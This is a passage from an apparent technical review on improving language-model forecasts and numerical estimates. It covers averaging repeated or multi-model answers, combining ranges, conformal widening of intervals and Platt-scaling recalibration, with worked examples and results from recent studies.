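The researcher should also record the width and centre of each range, because coverage alone would not identify the cause. If ranges after a guess are narrower but have the same centres, the model is probably staying too close to its guess. If they have the same width but their centres vary more between calls, the more likely cause is the random choice of guess. If they are wider and contain the truth more often, the model resembles Block and Harper's participants. In that case, the format that presents the guess as someone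 else's proposal would show whether the ranges improve only when the model writes the guess itself.

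## Asking for several estimates and combining them

If a model's guess is partly random, averaging several replies should bring the estimate closer to the truth. *Repeated calls* put the same question to one model several times, while *multi-estimate elicitation* asks for several candidates in one call, sometimes with a weight for each. A *model ensemble* combines estimates from different models. Averaging helps less when the estimates share the same errors, and the amount of shared error differs between these methods.

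### How overlapping errors limit averaging

Suppose $n$ estimates all tend to be too high by $b$. Around that tendency, each has a typical error of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $n$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ and adding the bias gives the expected squared error of the average:

$$E_n=b^2+\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

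Adding more estimates shrinks only the last term. If four unbiased sales forecasts are each typically off by 20 units and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 10. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 15.8, and even averaging a thousand such forecasts would leave an error of 14.1. A set of $n$ estimates with correlation $\rho$ is worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, as the table shows.

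| Correlation | 3 estimates | 10 estimates | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses a measured value from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, so the three together gave little more information than one. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

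Part of that 0.77 comes from unavoidable luck. If two people give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and it lands heads, both are off by 0.5 in the same direction, though neither made a mistake. But the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so much of the models' error was avoidable, at least for people who could follow the news. All three models also leaned toward "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. The published figures imply that a plain average of the three would have scored about 0.150, better than the best single model but still much worse than the crowd.

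### Two guesses from one person, many from one model

In 2008 Vul and Pashler tested whether averaging two guesses from the same person improves accuracy. They asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. According to *Measuring the crowd within again*, a preregistered replication, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The gain was larger among people who gave the second guess three weeks later, presumably because they remembered less of their first guess.

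In 2009, Herzog and Hertwig tried to get the same benefit without the wait by telling people to assume their first estimate was wrong and make a second one based on different considerations. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for people who were just asked to guess twice. Critics replied that people who are just asked to guess again often repeat their first answer, which could explain the difference.

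A model can be asked again without a three-week wait, because a new call starts with no memory of the last one. But every call uses the same trained network, so the network's errors recur, and combining the answers removes only the part of the error that varies from call to call. If the software always picks the most probable token, the answers barely vary, and combining a hundred of them adds almost nothing.

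Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested repeated calls and ensembles with 960 prompts to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The eight tasks were five order-of-magnitude puzzles and three questions about disguised financial data. Averaging within a model and across models both reduced the error, by up to 37 percentage points of the true value. With only eight tasks, one or two puzzles on which a model's answers scatter over several powers of ten could account for much of such a gain, however many prompts each task received.

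### Several candidates in one call

When a model lists several estimates in a single call, it writes each one with the earlier ones in its context, so they are not separate draws. Jhang compared this format with direct answers by asking for either one number or five estimates with weights that sum to 1. For the chance that Tomasz, the keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol listed 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, compared with the 2% the model had given when asked for one number.

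Jhang fixed 45 tests in advance across five model settings, and 11 of them confirmed an effect in a particular direction. At most five of those 11 were about the format, since four compared separate calls with a joint call and two compared ways of wording a question about hindsight.

Only one of the 45 effects was reliably larger than the minimum Jhang had set, and it made the answer worse. Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. Asking for five estimates moved the answer about ten points further from 100%. This may be simply because a list of different probabilities can't average 100%, but on the same test, asking for five estimates moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer about four points closer. Five estimates also helped slightly on a hindsight test, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high effort, learned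 an outcome and had to ignore it. Its direct answers overcorrected, rating the outcome 4.0 points lower than before, while with five estimates the rating was only 0.5 points higher.

Anchoring also changed in both directions. In Qwen3-8B, which nearly copied random anchors when it answered directly, the anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34. In gpt-oss-120b it rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang reports both changes as descriptive results. A simple explanation, which nobody has tested, could account for both. Suppose the true value is 600 and the anchors are 900 and 400. A model that knows the answer says 600 with either anchor. If it has to fill five lines and gives the anchor a total weight of 0.2, its estimates become 660 and 560, and the index is 0.20. A model that would otherwise copy the anchor also has to write down other values, which reduce the anchor's effect. The format would therefore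 help where direct answers are bad and harm where they are good.

**Asking for weights.** In a later experiment with four other model settings, Jhang separated the request for weights from the arithmetic of using them. The problems had exact answers. Some required combining a base rate with a test result by Bayes' rule, and others asked for the overall success rate of two groups described by either their successes or their failures. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

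| | One number | Step-by-step arithmetic | Candidates, no weights | Candidates with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Two-group problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between success and failure wording | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three figures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang averaged the candidates from those same replies with equal weights, the figures changed by less than 0.07 points, so the harm came from the candidates the models wrote when they also had to supply weights. The format had a clear advantage over a single number only on the two-group problems. That advantage came largely from Gemma 4 26B, and leaving out one model could eliminate it. Simply asking the models to work through the arithmetic gave better results than any of the lists.

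How the estimates are averaged does matter in other cases. In Jhang's trial runs on similar problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an error of 0.88 points with its own weights and 5.89 with equal weights. A model that has calculated the answer may put nearly all the weight on it and fill the remaining lines with values that aren't real estimates. If it gives 50% a weight of 0.96, and 40%, 45%, 55% and 70% a weight of 0.01 each, the weighted average is 50.1% and the plain average is 52%. If a model has been asked for weights, it is better to use them, but asking for them is not a way to improve accuracy.

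In the hearsay experiment, where the scenes had no exact probabilities, Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates made answers at the ends of the scale less common in all 15 configurations. Averaging has this effect whether or not the extreme answer is right. Answers also usually moved less in response to new evidence, by up to 13.7 points. For Gemma 4 31B, the weighted average moved 2.9 points less than a direct answer and the plain average 7.0 points less, while the estimate with the highest weight moved 0.6 points more.

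### Averaging ranges, joining them and revising them

With ranges, the obvious step is to average the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. But the width of the result is the average of the widths:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i l_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i-l_i)$$

Suppose three calls return 90% ranges of 40–60, 43–63 and 46–66. Each is 20 wide, and so is their average, 43–63, so averaging doesn't widen ranges that are too narrow. The *union*, from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, is 40–66. If the true value is 65, the average misses it and has an interval score of 60, while the union contains it and scores 26 (lower is better). If the true value is 55, both contain it and the average scores better, with 20 against 26.

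Bahaj and colleagues tried both on GPT-4o-mini's answers to exam and finance questions. They also tried *self-refinement*, in which the model was shown several of its earlier ranges as if they were answers from a group of people, picked the most likely one and then proposed a better one. The table shows the percentage of ranges that contained the true answer, averaged over requested confidence levels from 60% to 95%. The sets of nine included ranges from different confidence levels.

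| | Finance | Medicine | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range | 18.3 | 60.3 | 68.0 |
| Average of three | 18.7 | 56.5 | 65.2 |
| Average of nine | 19.2 | 53.2 | 61.8 |
| Union of three | 33.9 | 70.6 | 76.1 |
| Union of nine | 55.0 | 81.8 | 84.6 |
| Model's pick from three | 18.1 | 60.6 | 67.5 |
| Model's new range after seeing three | 14.9 | 51.0 | 58.9 |

Averaging the ranges lowered coverage on medical and general questions. Outliers could easily cause this. If two calls return 11–13 and a third is ten times too high, at 110–130, the average is 44–52, which misses a true value of 12 even though two of the three ranges contained it. Taking the median of each bound would give 11–13. Bahaj and colleagues also tried giving narrower ranges more weight, treating narrowness as a sign of precision, and coverage on general questions fell to 46.7%. However, their formula does not work for ranges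 of zero width, so this figure may overstate how unreliable the narrow ranges were.

The union always covers at least as much as any range in it, so coverage was certain to rise, but it rose less than it would have if the ranges had missed independently. If a medical range misses 39.7% of the time and the misses are independent, all three ranges miss only 6% of the time, and the union should contain the truth in at least 94% of cases. It did so in 70.6%. For finance, the same calculation gives 45%, against an observed 33.9%. The model's ranges tended to miss on the same questions, which fits the earlier evidence that many of them were in the wrong place altogether.

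A union of ranges also has no nominal confidence level of its own. It grows with every call, so its coverage depends on how many calls the user makes. On general questions, the union of three ranges contained the truth about 76% of the time whether the prompt had asked for 60% or 95% ranges.

Self-refinement did worst. The ranges the model picked from the set were about as good as ones picked at random, and the new ranges it proposed contained the truth 3 to 9 percentage points less often than a single range did. One possible reason is that the prompt described the ranges as answers from different people. Agreement between several people would justify a narrower range, but three replies from one model mostly repeat each other, so their agreement adds little evidence.

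### Combining different models

Models from different companies at least have a chance of making different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that makes the benefit exact. For forecasts $p_1,\dots,p_n$ with average $\bar p$ and an outcome $o$,

$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

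If two models give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 from their mean of 0.7, so the disagreement term is 0.01, and the mean forecast has a squared error of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. The mean forecast's squared error is never higher than the average of its members' squared errors, but it can be higher than the best member's. Adding a bad model to increase disagreement also raises the members' average squared error.

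Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among several models, using 113 Metaculus questions and a search system that supplied each model with evidence. The best combination took two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained on forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Dropping Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since either could replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the rest.

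The researchers allowed at most three forecasts per model, so every team of five forecasts had to mix models. Their test with freely varying weights is better evidence for mixing. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. All these gains are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best mixtures on the same 113 questions they scored them on.

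**Learned weights.** In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models without search access on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the plain average had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343 (lower is better). A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. The regression and the network both beat every individual model.

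However, answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Compared with that baseline, the plain average of 15 models was worse, the neural network was slightly worse, and the regression was barely better. Much of the learned methods' gain may come from pulling overconfident forecasts toward the middle. Douven also found a formula that uses only two models. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and puts the result through a curve that keeps every answer between 27% and 73%. This formula scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression. The learned methods did extract some information, because their AUROC was 0.63 and 0.66, while the plain average's was 0.50, no better than chance.

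Douven attributes the gain to differences in the models' errors, because the regression tended to give larger weights to models whose errors overlapped less with the others' (a correlation of 0.48), while the weights were almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, the first correlation falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

**Training-data contamination.** On Douven's original 208 questions, the average of ten commercial models scored 0.254 and that of five small open models 0.345, a gap of 35.8%. On the 94 later questions, the gap was 8.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Most of the commercial models' apparent advantage came from questions whose outcomes could have been in their training data. This contamination is a particular hazard for ensembles because weights based on past accuracy will favor models trained on the answers,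 an advantage those models lose on real forecasts. Douven's regression was also fitted to such questions, so cleaner training data might have given it better weights.

Even with this help, the models forecast less accurately than the market. GPT-5.2 scored 0.338 on the 208 questions, while Manifold's prices from September 2024, when the model's training data ended, scored 0.204 (lower is better). Schoenegger and colleagues had found the median of 12 models statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people, but their test had only 31 questions, and, as Douven points out, the people in the crowd did not trade and react to one another as traders in a market do.

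**Letting models discuss.** Models can also exchange arguments before anyone averages. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, showed Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite photographs of a jar and asked how many disks it held. Groups of three, one of each model, then chatted in short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a number. Errors are squared differences between base-10 logarithms:

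| Estimate | Squared error | Typical factor by which it missed |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Average of the three | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Agreed number | 0.164 | 2.5 |
| One model, asked again after the discussion | 0.159 | 2.5 |

Discussion helped more than averaging, and more than letting the models see one another's numbers without talking. Groups made of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports the same contrast from earlier work but notes that nobody in that work directly measured whether differences in the models' errors were the reason. The gain is also modest in practical terms, since a group that agrees on 250 disks when there are 100 is still far off. With independent errors, averaging three models would have cut the squared error from 0.230 to 0.077. It actually fell to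 0.195, which implies an overlap of about 0.77 between the models' errors, the same as in Spiro's forecasts.

### Noise and shared error

Averaging reduces the noise that varies from one estimate to the next, but not the errors that the estimates share, such as a wrong belief common to all the models or an anchor included in every prompt. Suppose the true value is 600, the prompt mentions 900, and a model's replies scatter around 880 with a typical deviation of 40. The average of a hundred replies will be within a few units of 880, which is still about 280 too high.

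Some errors shared across estimates become noise if the user varies their cause between calls. The user can rotate the answer options to address position effects, and use different models to address mistakes peculiar to one of them. If the prompt contains an irrelevant anchor, deleting it is easier than varying it.

A user with a record of past questions can estimate in advance how much repeated calls will reduce the error. If a model's single estimates are typically off by 20 units and its replies to the same question typically vary by 5, averaging unlimited calls would reduce the error only to $\sqrt{20^2-5^2}$, or 19.4, so a second call is hardly worth paying for. If the replies vary by 15 instead, the limit is 13.2, and averaging four calls already reduces the error to 15.2.

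## Correcting ranges and probabilities after they are given

A forecaster who knows how far a model's past ranges missed can widen its new ranges to match, without access to the model's internals or a theory of why the ranges were too narrow. Forecasters can correct event probabilities in a similar way, but these may be too cautious rather than too confident.

### Widening ranges by past misses

*Conformal correction* uses a record of past misses to decide how much to widen each new range. The forecaster collects $n$ past questions whose answers are now known and which the same model answered in the same format. For each range from $l_i$ to $u_i$ with true value $y_i$, the forecaster computes

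$$s_i=\max(l_i-y_i,\;y_i-u_i)$$

The score is the distance by which the truth fell outside the range. If the truth fell inside, the score is negative and its size is the distance from the truth to the nearer bound. The table shows ten invented sales forecasts with 80% ranges.

| Range | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40–60 | 55 | −5 |
| 100–130 | 142 | 12 |
| 20–35 | 31 | −4 |
| 70–90 | 64 | 6 |
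| 55–75 | 65 | −10 |
| 80–100 | 103 | 3 |
| 30–50 | 48 | −2 |
| 60–85 | 52 | 8 |
| 90–120 | 145 | 25 |
| 45–60 | 46 | −1 |

Next, the forecaster sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the nominal level and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The sorted scores are −10, −5, −4, −2, −1, 3, 6, 8, 12 and 25, so the ninth is 12. The forecaster lowers every new lower bound by 12 and raises every new upper bound by 12, which turns a range of 50–70 into 38–82. Only five of the ten original ranges contained the truth, but nine would have done so with this widening. If the ninth score had been negative, the same rule would have narrowed the ranges.

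### The guarantee and its limits

The corrected range for a new question has at least an 80% chance of containing the truth. Suppose the new question's score is added to the ten old ones and all eleven are sorted. If the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new questions is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the eleven positions. The corrected range contains the truth if the score lands in one of the lowest nine, which has a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. Exchangeability is the only condition, so the scores don't have to follow a bell curve and the model doesn't have to be sensible.

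A 90% range needs at least nine past cases, and a 99% range needs at least 99. With only ten cases, the formula for a 99% range requires an eleventh score, which doesn't exist.

The 82% is also an average over all the sets of ten questions the forecaster might have collected. For any one set, the coverage of future ranges typically differs from that average by about 11 percentage points. With 500 past cases and 90% ranges, the typical difference is only about 1.3 points.

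The guarantee also does not apply to each question separately. Suppose half of a shop's forecasts are for established products and half for new ones. The corrected ranges might contain the truth 98% of the time for established products and 62% for new ones, which still averages 80%. A manager who asks mostly about new products would be badly misled. Separate corrections for the two groups would solve this, but each would need its own record of past cases.

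A simpler improvement is to divide each miss by the width of its range before sorting, so that the correction is a percentage of the range's width. If the ninth value in the sorted list is 0.4, a range of 50–70 is extended by 8 on each side and a range of 500–700 by 80. This helps if the model already gives wider ranges on harder questions.

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in forecasting because conditions change. Misses recorded in a calm year are a poor guide to how to correct ranges given in a recession, and an update to the model can make the record obsolete. The record may also contain too many short-term questions, because those are resolved first. A forecaster can recompute the correction from recent cases only, so that it adapts faster, but this leaves fewer cases to estimate it from. A hundred sales forecasts from the same month may also all miss for the same reason, and so provide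 much less information than a hundred independent ones.

### Corrections tested on order-of-magnitude questions

Epstein and colleagues applied conformal correction to the FermiEval questions, on which 99% ranges had contained the truth only 65% of the time. The corrected ranges came very close to the requested coverage for all three models in the main test. The average interval score (lower is better) fell by 25.2% at the 90% level, 27.8% at 95% and 59.4% at 99%. The gain is largest at 99% partly because the score there adds 200 points for each unit by which a range misses the truth, compared with 20 at the 90% level.

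The training and test questions came from the same school competition, so the exchangeability condition was easy to meet. The experiment doesn't show how well the correction would work if the questions changed.

Good coverage can also require very wide ranges. If the researchers used all 500 training questions, they widened every 99% range by the fifth-largest miss, so a few questions with extremely large answers determined the widening for all the others. GPT-4o-mini's corrected 99% ranges had an average score of 109, measured in powers of ten. Even if width made up only a fifth of that score, a typical range would have spanned about 22 powers of ten, which is too wide to be useful for estimating something like the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania.

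**Ranges from token probabilities.** Epstein and colleagues also built ranges without using the model's stated bounds. They asked GPT-4o-mini for a single whole-number exponent and recorded the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens. They then added exponents in order of probability until the total passed the requested level, and used the lowest and highest of these as the bounds. For example, if the probabilities are 0.50 for 12, 0.30 for 13, 0.14 for 11 and 0.06 for 30, the 90% range is 11 to 13. The 99% range is 11 to 30, because the first three exponents total only 0.94.

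| Level | Coverage, stated ranges | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated ranges | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Token probabilities raised coverage at every level, but at 90% they widened the ranges so much that the interval score got worse. Stray exponents, like the 30 in the example, may be the cause. Conformal correction had the best score throughout. Token probabilities have the advantage of needing no record of past questions, although the researchers also describe a version with one setting tuned on the training questions. The method requires that the provider reveal enough token probabilities, which ruled out the Claude and Grok models in this test, and that the answer fit into one token.

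**Outer quantiles over repeated calls.** The third proposal follows from the perception tunnel, the theory that each call uses only a random slice of the model's full belief. The user requests a 90% range many times, then uses the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds as the new range. With 100 calls, these are roughly the fifth-lowest lower bound and the fifth-highest upper bound.

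Under the theory, the result converges on the correct range whatever the size of the slice. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, the lower bounds are spread evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% points of the full belief. The point one-twentieth of the way between them is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5%, the correct lower bound for a 90% range. Unlike a union of ranges, the result doesn't keep growing as the user makes more calls.

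Epstein and colleagues proved this result but did not test it on a model. Taking outer quantiles can't help when a model gives the same wrong range every time, because the quantiles just reproduce that range. Earlier results from Bahaj and colleagues also suggest a limit. When they joined nine of GPT-4o-mini's ranges for a finance question, the union still missed the truth 45% of the time, and outer quantiles of those ranges could only be narrower.

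### Ranges from internal activations

Repeated calls take a lot of compute, and much of the information they provide may already be inside the model before it writes a digit. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* tested this mainly on Llama-2-7B, an older open model that writes numbers one digit at a time. The researchers gave the model series of numbers to continue, drew 100 samples of the next number for each, and trained a small network, called a *probe*, to predict the spread of those samples from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt.

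The probe estimates seven *quantiles*, the values below which 2.5%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 97.5% of the samples fall. For each quantile, it first predicts the order of magnitude and then the value on that scale, since otherwise errors on numbers in the thousands would swamp errors on numbers below one. The training penalty for an estimate $\hat q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ and a sample $y$ is

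$$\max\bigl(\tau(y-\hat q),\;(1-\tau)(\hat q-y)\bigr)$$

For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for an estimate one unit too low and 0.05 for an estimate one unit too high. The average penalty is therefore smallest when 5% of the samples lie above the estimate.

A similar probe, trained to predict the average of the model's samples, forecast the next number in a series about as accurately as averaging 20 to 25 samples did, so one pass through the model can replace many. But the probes for ranges were less reliable on unfamiliar data. When training and testing drew on the same collection of real-world series, the 90% ranges contained 88.5% of the model's samples. On datasets the probe had not seen, they contained 82.1%, and ranges from a probe trained only on artificial series contained 67.7%.

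These figures measure only agreement with the model's own samples. A user who wants ranges for the true value would still need to compare the probe's ranges with past outcomes, and could apply conformal correction to them. The method also requires access to hidden states and a new probe for each model, so ordinary users of commercial systems can't use it.

### Recalibrating the probability of an event

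A yes-or-no forecast has no range to widen. Instead, the forecaster learns a curve that converts each stated probability $p$ into a corrected one, $p'$. The usual choice, *Platt scaling*, is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This raises the stated odds to the power $b$ and multiplies the result by $e^a$. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. If $b$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0, the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. If $b$ is 2, they become 16 to 1, or 94%. The forecaster fits $a$ and $b$ to past outcomes by logistic regression.

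*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) applies the formula to prediction-market prices and explains how to interpret $a$ and $b$. The intercept $a$ measures a general lean toward "yes" or "no". When $a$ is close to zero, a $b$ above 1 means that the stated probabilities were too close to 50%, and a $b$ below 1 means that they were too extreme.

| Stated | $b=\sqrt3$, $a=0$ | $b=0.5$, $a=0$ | $b=1$, $a=-0.5$ |
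|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 33% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% | 71% |

As long as $b$ is positive, recalibration keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't make a model better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

### Evidence of too much caution

Alur and colleagues improved their forecasts by moving them away from 50%. They argue that models hedge, probably because of training on human feedback, so that an event with a true probability of 85% might get only 60%. Changing the prompt did little to prevent this. They averaged ten forecasts for each of 498 ForecastBench questions and applied Platt scaling with $b=\sqrt3$, a value from earlier theoretical work. The Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (lower is better). When they instead fitted the curve to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, which is little more than half the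 improvement.

The hedging may come from the averaging as much as from the models. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 80%. Together, the two pieces justify odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the forecasts is still 80%. Human forecasts show the same pattern. Alur and colleagues tried different values of $b$ on the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and the best value was 1.72, practically the same as $\sqrt3$. Nothing peculiar to the training of language models can explain this result in humans.

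Individual forecasts can also be too cautious. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, a May 2026 post by a company that builds forecasting agents, describes several cases involving Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether New Yorkers would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in the 2025 election for mayor. The agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections had drawn 1.22 times as many voters as primaries. It calculated a turnout of 1.34 million but called the ratio unstable and put the chance of exceeding 1.3 million at 25%. More than 2 million people voted.

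In another case, the agent described how the United Nations Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, and named a precedent, but gave the event an 8% chance. The Council later adopted such a resolution in the way the agent had described.

These cases support a different correction from the one the AIA Forecaster's results support. Forecasts of 25% and 8% lean toward "no" rather than toward 50%, so a $b$ of $\sqrt3$ would have lowered them further, to 13% and 1.4%. Raising them requires a positive $a$. The post also includes an 85% forecast that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value, which appears too confident because the loss didn't happen.

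The cases also come from the agent's worst forecasts. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), expert forecasters reviewed 130 of 1,417 questions, chosen because the agent had scored badly on them or had done much worse than a stronger system. They found serious reasoning errors in 24, and retreating from a good analysis to a more conservative figure was only one of several types. Across the whole set, calibration error contributed 0.005 to the agent's Brier score of 0.131, so a perfect recalibration curve could have lowered the score by only that much.

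A model that seldom gives extreme forecasts can still be accurate. In FutureSearch's next benchmark, run from June to August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate single model, although it gave forecasts with at least 98% certainty less often than most other models.

### Evidence of too much confidence

Other tests have found errors in the opposite direction. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Every model was overconfident, with an expected calibration error between 0.120 and 0.395. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a forecaster who gave every event a 40% probability, the overall rate at which the events occurred. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration. Its published result implies a Brier score of about 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50%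 to every question. Multiplying its log-odds by $\sqrt3$ would have made its forecasts even worse.

The error was much smaller in another test without search. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For events after mid-2025, calibration error contributed 0.012 to a Claude Opus model's Brier score of 0.193. The paper describes the models' forecasts as hedged, but this figure does not show the direction of the error.

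Question difficulty probably explains part of the conflict. Alur and colleagues call ForecastBench relatively easy, and their system could search the news. Using lifespan questions, Michael and colleagues showed that the same models can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. The number of forecasts averaged also matters, since an average of ten runs is less extreme than most single runs. None of these studies varied difficulty, search and averaging separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

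A forecaster needs to know more about a model than whether it is "overconfident". In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), for example, a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and then tried to resolve them. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
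|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Pulling the estimates toward 50%, the obvious remedy for overconfidence, would fail here because every estimate was already at or above 50% and would stay there. A line through the 50–59% and 80–89% groups has an $a$ of about −3.2 and a $b$ of about 1.7, so the estimates needed to be shifted far down and spread *further* apart. This correction turns a stated 80% into 31%. These numbers are rough because they rest on five solved problems. The estimates did contain useful information, since a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one 71% of the time.

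### Estimating the direction of the correction

A correction in the wrong direction can make a forecast worse than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose a model assigns 80% to events that happen 65% of the time. This miscalibration adds a penalty of $(0.80-0.65)^2$, or 0.023, to its Brier score. Applying $b=\sqrt3$ raises the forecast to 92% and increases the penalty to 0.071, about three times as much. If the events happened 92% of the time instead, the same correction would remove almost all of the penalty.

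The right direction for a correction can differ between types of question even for one model, as it did between easy and hard lifespan questions. A correction can allow for such differences by adding a separate offset for each source of questions. Murphy compared this method with a single curve. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, on questions without a crowd forecast, the single curve raised the Brier Index by 1.48 points and the version with offsets raised it by 1.80. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, recalibration produced no clear overall gain.

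How a model gets its information also affects its calibration. Liptay and colleagues tested four models twice on the same questions, once using their own searches and once using prepared research summaries. The table shows how much calibration error added to each Brier score.

| Model | Own search | Prepared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.012 | 0.012 |
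| GPT-5.4 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.003 | 0.020 |

Calibration error at least doubled for three of the four models, so a curve fitted under one elicitation protocol may not suit another. Training also changes how much there is to correct. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted Platt scaling separately for each model and scientific domain. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for four untrained models, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three trained ones. The models' ability to rank the cases hardly changed.

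Separate curves for every type of question soon run short of data. With 50 past forecasts near 80%, the share that come true will typically stray about six points from the true rate by chance. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) handles this by blending a curve for each question type with an overall curve, in a test on probabilities from an external source rather than a model. A type with $n$ past questions gets the weight

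$$\beta=\frac{n}{n+50}$$

and the overall curve gets the rest. Suppose the overall $b$ is 0.8 and the fit for economic questions alone gives 1.4. With ten past economic questions, the blended value is 0.9, which still pulls forecasts toward 50%. With 50 it is 1.1, and with 200 it is 1.28, so the correction changes direction only as evidence accumulates.

Like ensemble weights, the correction should be fitted to questions whose outcomes the model could not have learned in training. For the Opus forecasts on Polymarket questions, calibration error added 0.023 to the Brier score for events up to the end of 2024 and 0.012 for events after mid-2025, though the difference could be chance. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* also fits each correction only to outcomes known before the forecast. A forecaster can check a correction curve before using it by fitting it to older questions and scoring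 it on newer ones.
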